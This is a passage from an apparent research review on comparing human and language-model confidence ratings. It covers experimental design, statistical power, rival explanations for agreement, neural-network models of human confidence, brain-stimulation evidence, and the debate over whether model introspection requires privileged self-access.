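**Observers.** To test whether a rater's confidence contains private information, researchers should show other people and models the same questions and answers and ask how likely each answer is to be right. The observers should know about as much as the rater, because a model that knows Australia's capital can tell that a person's answer of "Sydney" is wrong without knowing anything about that person. Researchers should therefore compare people with other people, and models with other models of similar accuracy. They should also test whether a rater's own confidence still helps predict whether the answer is right after accounting for the average rating from many observers.

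**Surface features.** Researchers can train a simple program to predict success from visible features, such as the length of the question, the number of clues or how well known the towns are. A second version can also use the person's response time or the model's written reasoning. The training should use separate questions. If the program predicts success as well as the ratings do, the ratings may be based on the same features.

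**Paraphrases.** People and models should both get several versions of each question and rating scale. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) found that people's personality scores hardly changed when researchers reworded the questionnaires (agreement between versions was 0.88 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect). Four models were generally less consistent. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) measured how much instructions, option symbols and wording changed models' answers, but acknowledges that, without a human group, it can't show how much of this variation people would share.

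**An independent measure of effort.** Researchers can correlate people's effort ratings with the time they take, and models' effort ratings with the number of reasoning tokens they use. They can also correlate both sets of ratings with the number of clues in each puzzle, which is the same for people and models. Token counts aren't useful for models that answer without written reasoning, so researchers can check those models' ratings only against the number of clues.

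### A worked design

The following design treats the town comparisons and the queue puzzles as separate tasks. All figures are per task, and the accuracy levels are assumptions that a pilot study would need to check.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Number taking part | 200 | 20, each from a different family |
| Practice questions used to set the level | 30 | 200 |
| Core questions answered | 50 of 100 | All 100 |
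| Adjusted questions answered | 50 | 200 |
| Answers per question from each agent | 1 | 12 |
| Expected accuracy on the core | 65% | 85% |
| Expected errors on the core | 17 or 18 each | 15 each |
| Expected accuracy on the adjusted set | 75% | 75% |
| Expected errors on the adjusted set | 12 or 13 each | 50 each |

Each person does one task, and the models do both. Every core question gets about 100 answers from people, enough for a fairly precise average. *RAIL* (2026), a test of models that process sound, had 24 people answer 100 of 640 questions each, which gave two to five answers per question. That is enough to calculate an overall human score but not to find out which questions people are sure about.

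The session takes people about an hour. Core and adjusted questions come in random order, so tiredness affects both equally. After each answer, people rate their confidence and one kind of effort. Peereboom and colleagues lost 9% of their participants to failed attention checks and rushed answers, so researchers should recruit about 220 people per task to end up with 200.

The models' 12 answers cover every combination of three paraphrases, two orders of the options and two wordings of effort. The models give each answer in a new conversation and produce 144,000 answers in total across the two tasks. Another 100 people per task act as observers. Each rates the answers to 50 core questions, so that each of the two possible answers to a question gets about 25 ratings. Each model also rates both answers to every core question, to serve as an observer for the other models. At £15 an hour, the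 rate paid in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, paying the 640 people would cost just under £10,000.

The core alone would produce too few errors to show whether models separate their right answers from their errors as well as people do. If a model's true AUROC2 is 0.70 and it makes 15 errors on the core, the 95% interval is about ±0.13. A very strong model might make only three errors, which would widen the interval to ±0.26. With 50 errors on the adjusted set, the interval is ±0.08.

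To find the smallest difference between the groups that the study could detect, researchers need to know how much AUROC2 varies between agents. On the adjusted set, a reasonable guess is a standard deviation of 0.10 for people and 0.09 for models, including the noise from the limited number of questions. The smallest difference that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting is then about:

2.95 × √(0.10² / 200 + 0.09² / 20) = 0.06

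Increasing the number of people from 200 to 2,000 would leave the detectable difference at 0.06, while increasing the number of models from 20 to 40 would lower it to just under 0.05. The number of models therefore limits the study far more than the number of people. Wrongly treating the 240 passes through the task as separate participants would give a detectable difference of 0.03 and lead to far too much confidence in a small gap.

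The design could easily detect a gap as large as the 0.14 that Hou and colleagues found across all their models, but it would probably miss a gap of 0.03, like the one in their largest models. With very large samples, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Servajean and Servajean, who used at least 10,000 trials per task, therefore defined in advance a range of differences too small to matter. Here that range could be ±0.07, half of the 0.14 gap. If the true difference were zero, the study would have about an 85% chance of showing that it lies within this range.

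By the same kind of calculation, the study could detect a difference of about 0.06 between people and models in how far effort leads or trails confidence. The gammas that Hoch and colleagues reported suggest a much larger difference. Ignoring ties, they imply that confidence led invested effort by about 0.12 in people, while effort led by 0.03 to 0.05 in models. On the core questions, the study could detect self-ratings outperforming a matched observer's ratings by about 0.02 in people and 0.06 in models. If people's and models' average confidence correlated at 0.5 across the 100 core questions, the 95% interval would be 0.34 to 0.63.

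Researchers should publish their predictions before collecting any data, including the results that would count against each hypothesis.

| Result | Hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|
| People have a higher AUROC2 on the adjusted sets, and the 95% interval excludes zero | People judge their own answers better than models do on this task |
| Models have a higher AUROC2 on the core, but the difference on the adjusted sets lies within ±0.07 | The models' apparent advantage came from getting more answers right |
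| Within each task, effort predicts errors better than confidence does in models but not in people | People and models differ in which rating is more informative |
| Effort beats confidence in models only when the two tasks are combined | Effort ratings mainly distinguish hard tasks from easy ones |
| Self-ratings predict success better than matched observers' ratings do, and still help once the observers' average is known | The rater has some private information about its own answers |
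| Self-ratings add nothing to observers' ratings or surface features | The ratings reflect difficulty that others can also see |
| People and models are sure about the same core questions almost as consistently as two halves of the human group are | Both follow the same differences between questions |
| A difference appears with one paraphrase but not with the others | The difference comes from the wording |

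The agreement between models and people needs to be compared with the agreement between two halves of the human group, because people don't agree perfectly with one another. In *CogGym*, two halves of the human participants agreed with an R² of 0.93 on text experiments after Wu and colleagues adjusted for the smaller samples, while the best model reached 0.59. Without the human figure, a reader couldn't tell whether 0.59 was close to the maximum.

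If the interval for the adjusted sets included zero but extended beyond 0.07, the study would support neither a difference nor equality, and the researchers would need to test more models. If people did better on the puzzles but not on the towns, the researchers could conclude only that the difference depends on the task.

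## What matching or differing ratings can show about mechanism

Systems that work very differently can produce matching ratings. A parallel study might therefore find that people and a language model are confident on the same questions and separate their right answers from their errors equally well, even if they judge their answers in different ways. Systems that work alike can also produce different ratings, so a difference in ratings doesn't establish a difference in mechanism.

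### Other explanations for a match

The simplest alternative to a shared mechanism is that the same questions are hard for both people and the model. If both do worse on poor sketches, and each has some way to detect the difficulty, both will give lower confidence ratings for those sketches, even if they detect it in unrelated ways.

People and models may also rely on the same visible features of a question. An obscure name makes a question look hard to both, even if the answer is easy. The shared scale of difficulty in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* may reflect such features, since it predicted performance poorly on the questions where the models disagreed.

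Imitation is harder to rule out as an explanation for matching ratings, because people often write about how sure they are and models learn from that text. A model could learn that people sound certain about famous capitals and doubtful about minor battles, then reproduce that pattern without using any information about its own answer.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give an example of a self-report that was probably imitation. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. Imitation is harder to detect in a confidence rating, because a model could answer "90%" either after checking its answer or by copying the way people talk.

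Questions that are easy for people but hard for a model can help test whether the model's confidence ratings imitate people's. High confidence on these questions would match how difficult they are for people rather than for the model, as expected from imitation. Low confidence would make imitation of people a less likely explanation, although the model may still be using knowledge of what is hard for language models in general.

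### How much agreement difficulty alone predicts

Researchers can calculate how closely people's and a model's confidence should agree if shared difficulty is the only link between them. Suppose that, across questions, each side's average confidence correlates at 0.9 with its own accuracy, and the two sides' accuracies correlate at 0.87. The 0.9s are invented, but 0.87 is the correlation that Cash and colleagues found between people and ChatGPT in Pictionary. The predicted correlation is the product of the three links:

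people's confidence to people's accuracy × people's accuracy to model's accuracy × model's accuracy to model's confidence

= 0.9 × 0.87 × 0.9 = 0.70

A confidence correlation of 0.70 would therefore not show that people and models share a process, beyond whatever makes the same questions hard for both. The actual correlation in Pictionary was 0.88. If the invented values were right, the difference between 0.88 and 0.70 would need another explanation.

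Chance is one possible explanation for the correlation of 0.88. With only 20 drawings, a true correlation of 0.70 would produce observed values between about 0.37 and 0.87 in 95% of studies, so 0.88 would be only slightly surprising.

Another possibility is that measured accuracy is a noisy guide to difficulty. Noise weakens all three links, so the calculation predicts too little agreement. Suppose that 90% of the variation in each side's measured accuracy reflects real differences between questions, and the rest is noise. The corrected prediction is:

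0.70 / (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.87

In this example, a small amount of noise is enough to explain almost the whole gap.

Running the model more times doesn't always remove this noise. If a model gives the same answer every time, its accuracy on each question is either 0% or 100%. That measures its success exactly but doesn't show whether it recognised a drawing easily or only barely. The model's confidence could still reflect that difference, and so could people's.

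The remaining possibility is that something besides difficulty affects both people's and the model's confidence. For example, both might be too confident about sketches that are clear but misleading. If measured accuracy had no noise, the parts of confidence unrelated to accuracy would have to correlate at about 0.92 to explain a correlation of 0.88. That is possible but unlikely, so researchers should suspect noise first.

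Even real agreement beyond what difficulty explains wouldn't show that people and the model monitor their answers in the same way, because the same surface cue could mislead both. Researchers should therefore measure surface features as well as accuracy, using the controls described earlier, and check how much agreement remains after accounting for both.

### Other explanations for a difference

Differences between people's and models' ratings also have competing explanations. In an invented example, a person and a model each answer 100 questions. Each has an internal signal with three levels, and the two signals are equally informative.

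| Internal signal | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 12 |
| Medium | 26 | 14 |
| High | 36 | 4 |

The person reports the three levels as 40%, 65% and 90%. These ratings are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC2 of 0.74. The model reports the low level as 60% and both of the others as 95%. It looks overconfident by 18 points, and its AUROC2 is 0.64. The whole difference comes from how the model turns the signal into a number, though a researcher might wrongly conclude that it monitors itself less well.

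A model's written ratings may well leave out useful information that the model contains, since models give the same few numbers most of the time. To check, researchers can train a program to predict from the model's internal states which answers are right. If the program does this much better than the written ratings do, the ratings are leaving out some of that information.

Instructions and goals can also make ratings differ. Steyvers and Peters point out that apparent overconfidence or underconfidence may be the best strategy for someone's particular goals. A doctor who mainly wants to avoid confident mistakes may give lower ratings than a quiz player with the same information. Training that rewards answers that sound sure can likewise shift a model's ratings.

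Steyvers and Peters suggest a deeper difference. Researchers usually think people form a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the information behind their answer, but language models may not do so unless prompted. The evidence about both people and language models is less clear than this contrast implies. Gemma evaluated its answer before it read any request for a rating, and Shekhar and Rahnev found no consistent advantage for models of human confidence that include a separate signal.

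### Function, algorithm and implementation

Whether two processes are "the same" depends on the level of description. In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels, often called function (what a system computes and why), algorithm (the steps it uses to compute it) and implementation (the physical parts that carry out those steps).

Suppose, for example, that one person works out 17 × 24 on paper and another looks it up in a printed table. They compute the same function by different algorithms. A calculator that follows the same steps as the first person uses the same algorithm but has a different implementation.

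For confidence, the function might be to estimate the chance that an answer is right. One algorithm would measure how far the evidence is from a cut-off, and another would check how consistently the same answer comes up. The implementation is neurons in people and arithmetic on computer chips in language models. Since we already know that the implementations differ, the open questions are about function and algorithm.

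A behavioural study can provide good evidence about function. If people's ratings and a model's ratings both rise with the chance that an answer is right, across many kinds of question, then both function at least partly as estimates of that chance.

Behaviour is weaker evidence about the algorithm, but it can rule some algorithms out. In the multiplication example, we couldn't tell the two methods apart from the answers alone, but the person with the paper should take longer for larger numbers, unlike the person with the table.

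Shekhar and Rahnev tested how well researchers can tell algorithms for confidence apart. They generated artificial data from each of their 14 models and checked whether their method identified the model that had produced the data. It usually did, but much less reliably when the task had only one level of difficulty. Researchers comparing algorithms therefore need to vary difficulty, even though a single level is better for calculating M-ratio.

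A single system may also use more than one algorithm. For example, the models that Yax and colleagues trained predicted their accuracy on familiar kinds of question but mostly predicted their own consistency on unfamiliar ones. They learned to predict consistency before accuracy. A model's ratings might therefore match people's on one set of topics but not on another, because the model has switched to a different signal.

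### A vision network as a model of human confidence

Researchers can also build a network as a hypothesis about the human algorithm and test it against people. Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) did this in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*. Their network recognises images and isn't a language model, but the study is an example of a careful test of mechanism.

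Sixty people saw 480 handwritten digits from 1 to 8, partly hidden by visual noise, for 0.3 seconds each. They named the digit and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Half the images had more noise than the others, and the instructions stressed speed in some blocks and accuracy in others. Each person saw every image twice.

RTNet processes the same image repeatedly, using slightly different random connection strengths each time. Each pass adds evidence for each digit, and the network answers when the total for one digit reaches a threshold. The number of passes represents response time. Confidence is the total for the chosen digit minus the total for the runner-up, so it is low when the two totals are close.

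The researchers trained 60 copies each of RTNet and three rival networks. They gave the networks the same digits as people but adjusted the amount of noise so that each network matched people's overall accuracy. Like people, all four networks were more confident when right than when wrong, so this pattern couldn't show which network worked most like a person.

A more demanding test was whether a network's results on individual images predicted a person's results on the same images. The table gives each network's correlation with individual people as a percentage of the correlation between one person and the rest of the group.

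| Network | Confidence | Response time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTNet | 65% | 80% | 63% |
| BLNet | 54% | 64% | 0% |
| MSDNet | 51% | 50% | 16% |
| CNet | 41% | 20% | 16% |

RTNet did best on all three measures, but its lead on confidence came partly from differences between the four conditions. For example, people and networks may both give lower ratings to noisier images. Within each condition, RTNet's confidence predictions were not significantly better than BLNet's or MSDNet's. Its response time predictions were better than the other three networks' in every condition.

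A match in confidence can reveal little about the algorithm. RTNet accumulates evidence over random passes. BLNet and MSDNet don't, and BLNet takes its confidence from the value its final layer gives to the chosen digit. Yet both matched people's confidence about as well as RTNet did when the conditions were analyzed separately. Response times distinguished the networks better.

RTNet also predicted the group's average confidence better than any single person did. This comparison favored RTNet, because averaging over 60 copies of the network removed noise that one person's ratings contain.

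RTNet has other limits as a model of people. It gave different answers to the two showings of an image 20% of the time, compared with 36% for people, although making its connections more variable could raise its figure. Each pass through the network is independent of earlier ones, while a brain's current state depends on its previous states. RTNet also lacks the feedback connections that are common in the brain's visual system.

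Rafiei and colleagues chose the formula for RTNet's confidence themselves, so the study tests one theory of the signal behind a rating but not how a person turns that signal into a number. This is its most important limit for research on self-ratings. *RTify* (Cheng et al., 2024) describes another network that can fit human response times, using a different kind of decision process, but the paper doesn't address confidence.

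### Stronger tests of a shared process

Some tests would provide better evidence of a shared process than matching ratings. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Result in both people and models | What it makes less likely | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence is high on the same questions | Unrelated ratings | Difficulty, surface cues or imitation |
| Changing a cue changes confidence in the same way | That shared difficulty is the only link | Imitation, or different processes that use the same cue |
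| The same changes affect confidence but not performance | That confidence simply follows performance | Different algorithms that separate answering from rating |
| Matched changes to internal processes have the same pattern of effects | That ratings are unconnected to internal states | Similar functions carried out by different algorithms |

A cue experiment changes one piece of information and keeps the questions the same. For example, Kelley and Lindsay showed people plausible wrong answers before a quiz, which raised people's confidence in those answers. Researchers could put the same words in a model's prompt. If the model's confidence also rose, the change wouldn't be explained by people and models finding the same questions hard.

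However, the model might respond for a different reason than people do. Seeing a word makes it come to mind faster for people, whereas a word earlier in a model's text can directly raise the probability of the same word later. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to vary details such as the delay, or warn people and models that the list contains wrong answers, and check whether the effects change in the same way.

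Dissociations are more informative because they show which parts of a process can vary separately. For example, *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity* reports that when people had to rearrange information in memory during a visual task, their confidence became less informative about whether they were right, without a comparable drop in task performance. If adding a second task to the prompt had the same effect on a model, that would be some evidence that rating an answer places similar demands on people and models. The evidence would be stronger if tasks that don't impair people's confidence ratings also didn't impair the model's.

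The most direct tests change the internal process. Researchers have raised and lowered models' confidence by steering their internal states, and they can disturb activity in people's brains with magnetic pulses or weak currents. Deciding which interventions match is difficult because no layer of a language model corresponds to a particular brain region, so researchers can match them only by their effects.

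One shared effect wouldn't be enough to show that people and models produce their ratings by the same mechanism. In *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, Mattes and Soutschek (2025) found that a weak current over the upper middle part of the frontal lobes lowered people's confidence without changing their accuracy or speed. Steering Gemma's state after an answer also lowered its ratings, and it couldn't affect the answer because the answer was already in the prompt. But any system that answers first and rates second could show this pattern. A convincing match would need several interventions that each have a different effect, with the same set of effects in people and models.

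### The brain evidence on human confidence

Such a comparison also requires a reliable account of what the interventions do in people. Most of the evidence concerns the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes. *Thinking about thinking* combined 47 brain-imaging studies of people judging their own thinking and found consistent activity in several prefrontal regions, but also in the insula, the parietal cortex and the ventral striatum. Imaging can't show which of these regions the judgments depend on.

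Studies of people with brain damage provide better evidence. In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) compared seven people who had lost tissue at the front of the prefrontal cortex after surgery for tumours or epilepsy with 11 people with temporal lobe damage and 19 healthy people. Everyone judged which of two circles contained more dots and which of two words they had studied earlier. They completed 200 trials of each task and rated their confidence on every trial.

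| M-ratio | Prefrontal damage | Temporal damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Words | 1.04 | 0.92 | 1.09 |

The groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy or mean confidence on either task. But when people with prefrontal damage compared dots, their confidence was much less informative about which answers were right. On the word task, their confidence was as informative as other people's. It would be worth looking for a similar pattern in a language model, because it separates judging an answer from giving it, and judgments about dots from judgments about words.

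The study is also small. The damage extended beyond the region of interest, and the difference from the group with temporal damage was only borderline. People got about 65% of the dot comparisons right, a d′ of about 0.8, which is below the level at which Rahnev considers M-ratio stable. The result for words could also mean that judging one's memory is easier and therefore less affected by the same damage.

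Magnetic stimulation lets researchers briefly disrupt activity in a healthy brain and compare the same person's results with and without stimulation. In 2010, Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues applied 20 seconds of rapid pulses to each side of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer part of the frontal lobes. These pulses are thought to suppress activity for up to 20 minutes. The researchers kept accuracy on a visual task near 75% and reported that stimulation made people's ratings of how clearly they had seen the shapes less informative about whether they had answered correctly.

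Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017) failed twice to replicate this in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*. In the first experiment, they recruited 90 people, split them between five combinations of brain sites, and analysed data from 53 after exclusions. Stimulation had no significant effect at any site compared with stimulation at the top of the head. In the second experiment, 17 people had usable data after prefrontal stimulation. Their meta-d′ relative to d′ rose by 0.07 on average, whereas it had fallen by 0.35 in the original study.

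Bor and colleagues suspect that the original result came from unstable data. Meta-d′ becomes unreliable when someone gives nearly all their answers the same rating. By their criteria, 13 of the 20 people in the original study had at least one unstable block. When they put the excluded participants back into their own first experiment, they also found a significant difference, but it came more from an unexpected improvement in the control group than from a decline after prefrontal stimulation.

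The failed replication doesn't rule out an effect. The main comparison in the first experiment had 12 people per group, so it could reliably detect only a very large effect. The combined data from both experiments were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of the original size, which is moderate evidence against an effect of that size. Bor and colleagues also acknowledge that the stimulation may have been too weak to change something as subtle as the accuracy of confidence.

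Some of the original researchers criticised the replication, and Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) replied in *Response to Ruby et al* that the criticisms were misplaced. A planned study of 62 people might have helped settle the dispute, because a journal had approved its methods in advance. Martin, Lane and Hsu withdrew the study after recruiting only 20 people, citing the pandemic and the end of their funding (*Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*, 2022).

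Later studies have mostly reported effects, but they stimulated different sites and found effects on different aspects of confidence. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* reports that the lateral prefrontal cortex has a causal role in how well people judge their own perception of faces. Each participant also had stimulation at a control site. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation over the Orbitofrontal Cortex Enhances Self-Reported Confidence*, Saccenti, Moro and colleagues (2025) found that a current over the underside of the frontal lobes raised confidence and made it less informative. In Mattes and Soutschek's study, a current over another frontal region lowered confidence.

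*Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition* found that stimulating the very front of the brain changed how closely people's confidence followed their decisions about rewards. Those decisions had no right answers, so the study measured whether people were less confident when they valued two rewards similarly, which is a different ability from spotting a wrong answer.

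An experiment that combined a cue with brain stimulation may be the best template for comparing people with language models. In *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation*, a cue that created an expectation shifted people's confidence without changing its sensitivity, meaning how well it separated right answers from errors. The researchers then gave 44 people stimulation over the right parietal cortex and another 44 sham stimulation. Real stimulation reduced the shift and left sensitivity unchanged. Researchers could give a language model a similar cue and look for an internal change that removes the cue's effect without changing sensitivity.

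The prefrontal cortex probably contributes to people's confidence, since evidence from brain damage, imaging and stimulation supports this, but the role of each part is much less certain. In *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, Fleming and Dolan (2012) proposed that judging past performance depends on the outer part and that predicting future performance may depend on the middle part, which would fit the behavioural differences between these ratings. Until such claims are replicated, there is no settled human result against which to compare a finding that a model "works like the prefrontal cortex".

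### Whether introspection requires privileged access

Even if researchers knew how a rating came about, they could still disagree about whether to call the process introspection. The main dispute is whether introspection must give a system better access to its own states than an outsider has.

Comșa and Shanahan define a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Their example is temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks tokens. A model has no direct access to this setting. They asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote a plain factual sentence and answered "low", and at a high setting it wrote a strange one and answered "high".

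The temperature affected the style, the style affected the model's reasoning, and the reasoning produced the answer, so Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection. They don't count the story about reading a poem aloud, because nothing suggests that the events in it happened. People have no such temperature setting, so the model couldn't be copying human descriptions of one.

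In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) consider Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection too weak. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly reports a fever, and the fever caused the report through the thermometer reading. This meets the definition, but hardly anyone would call it introspection. Song and colleagues propose that a process is introspective only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than an outsider could get with equal or less computation.

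They tested the temperature example on four models from OpenAI and Google. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always said their temperature was high, and when told to write a factual one, they said it was low, whatever the actual setting. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same prompt and sentence.

These results help less than they seem to in choosing between the definitions, because the models judged their own temperature no better than chance. That gives little support for introspection under either definition. The stronger argument for the stricter definition is the practical one that asking the model adds nothing if an outsider can learn just as much from the text.

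Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could do the same reasoning in a hidden monologue that an outsider wouldn't see. Song and colleagues reply that an outsider could still prompt the model for a sentence and judge the result. But Comșa and Shanahan's definition has the advantage of matching theories in which people understand their own minds much as they understand other people's. A definition that requires special access could rule out part of what people ordinarily call introspection.

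More recent experiments test whether models have access to their internal states that doesn't depend on their own text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports inserting patterns into models' internal states and checking whether their self-reports changed accordingly. They sometimes did, most often in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but failures were more common. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) treats earlier work of this kind as a demonstration of privileged access, but *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes whether models have such access as debated. As a further test, it suggests training a different model to predict the first model's reports.

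People's self-ratings wouldn't all pass either standard. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as a clear case of privileged access, since people know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. Ratings of answers are less clear:

| Human self-rating | Must be accurate and caused by the state | Must also beat an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence based on how quickly an answer came to mind | Passes when accurate | Probably passes against someone who sees only the question, uncertain against someone who hears the hesitation |
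| Confidence based only on how hard the question looks | Fails, because it doesn't depend on the person's own state | Fails, because anyone can see the question |
| Chance of recognising an answer one can't recall | Probably passes | Passes against other people's ratings |
| Explanation of why one feels sure | Fails when the person only names a plausible cause | Fails when an outsider would name the same cause |

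The rating of future recognition comes from the 1986 study by Nelson and colleagues. In that study, the proportion of other people who knew the answer predicted recognition better than people's own ratings did. This doesn't count against people by Song and colleagues' standard, because testing many people takes far more work than asking one person, and the results give the outsider special knowledge.

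The stricter standard can also be harder for a model to meet than for a person, because an outsider can run a copy of the model on the same question, which isn't possible with a person. A fair comparison would therefore give observers of people and of models the same information, such as the question and the answer. A separate test would check whether a model's ratings add information beyond what an observer could get by running a copy.
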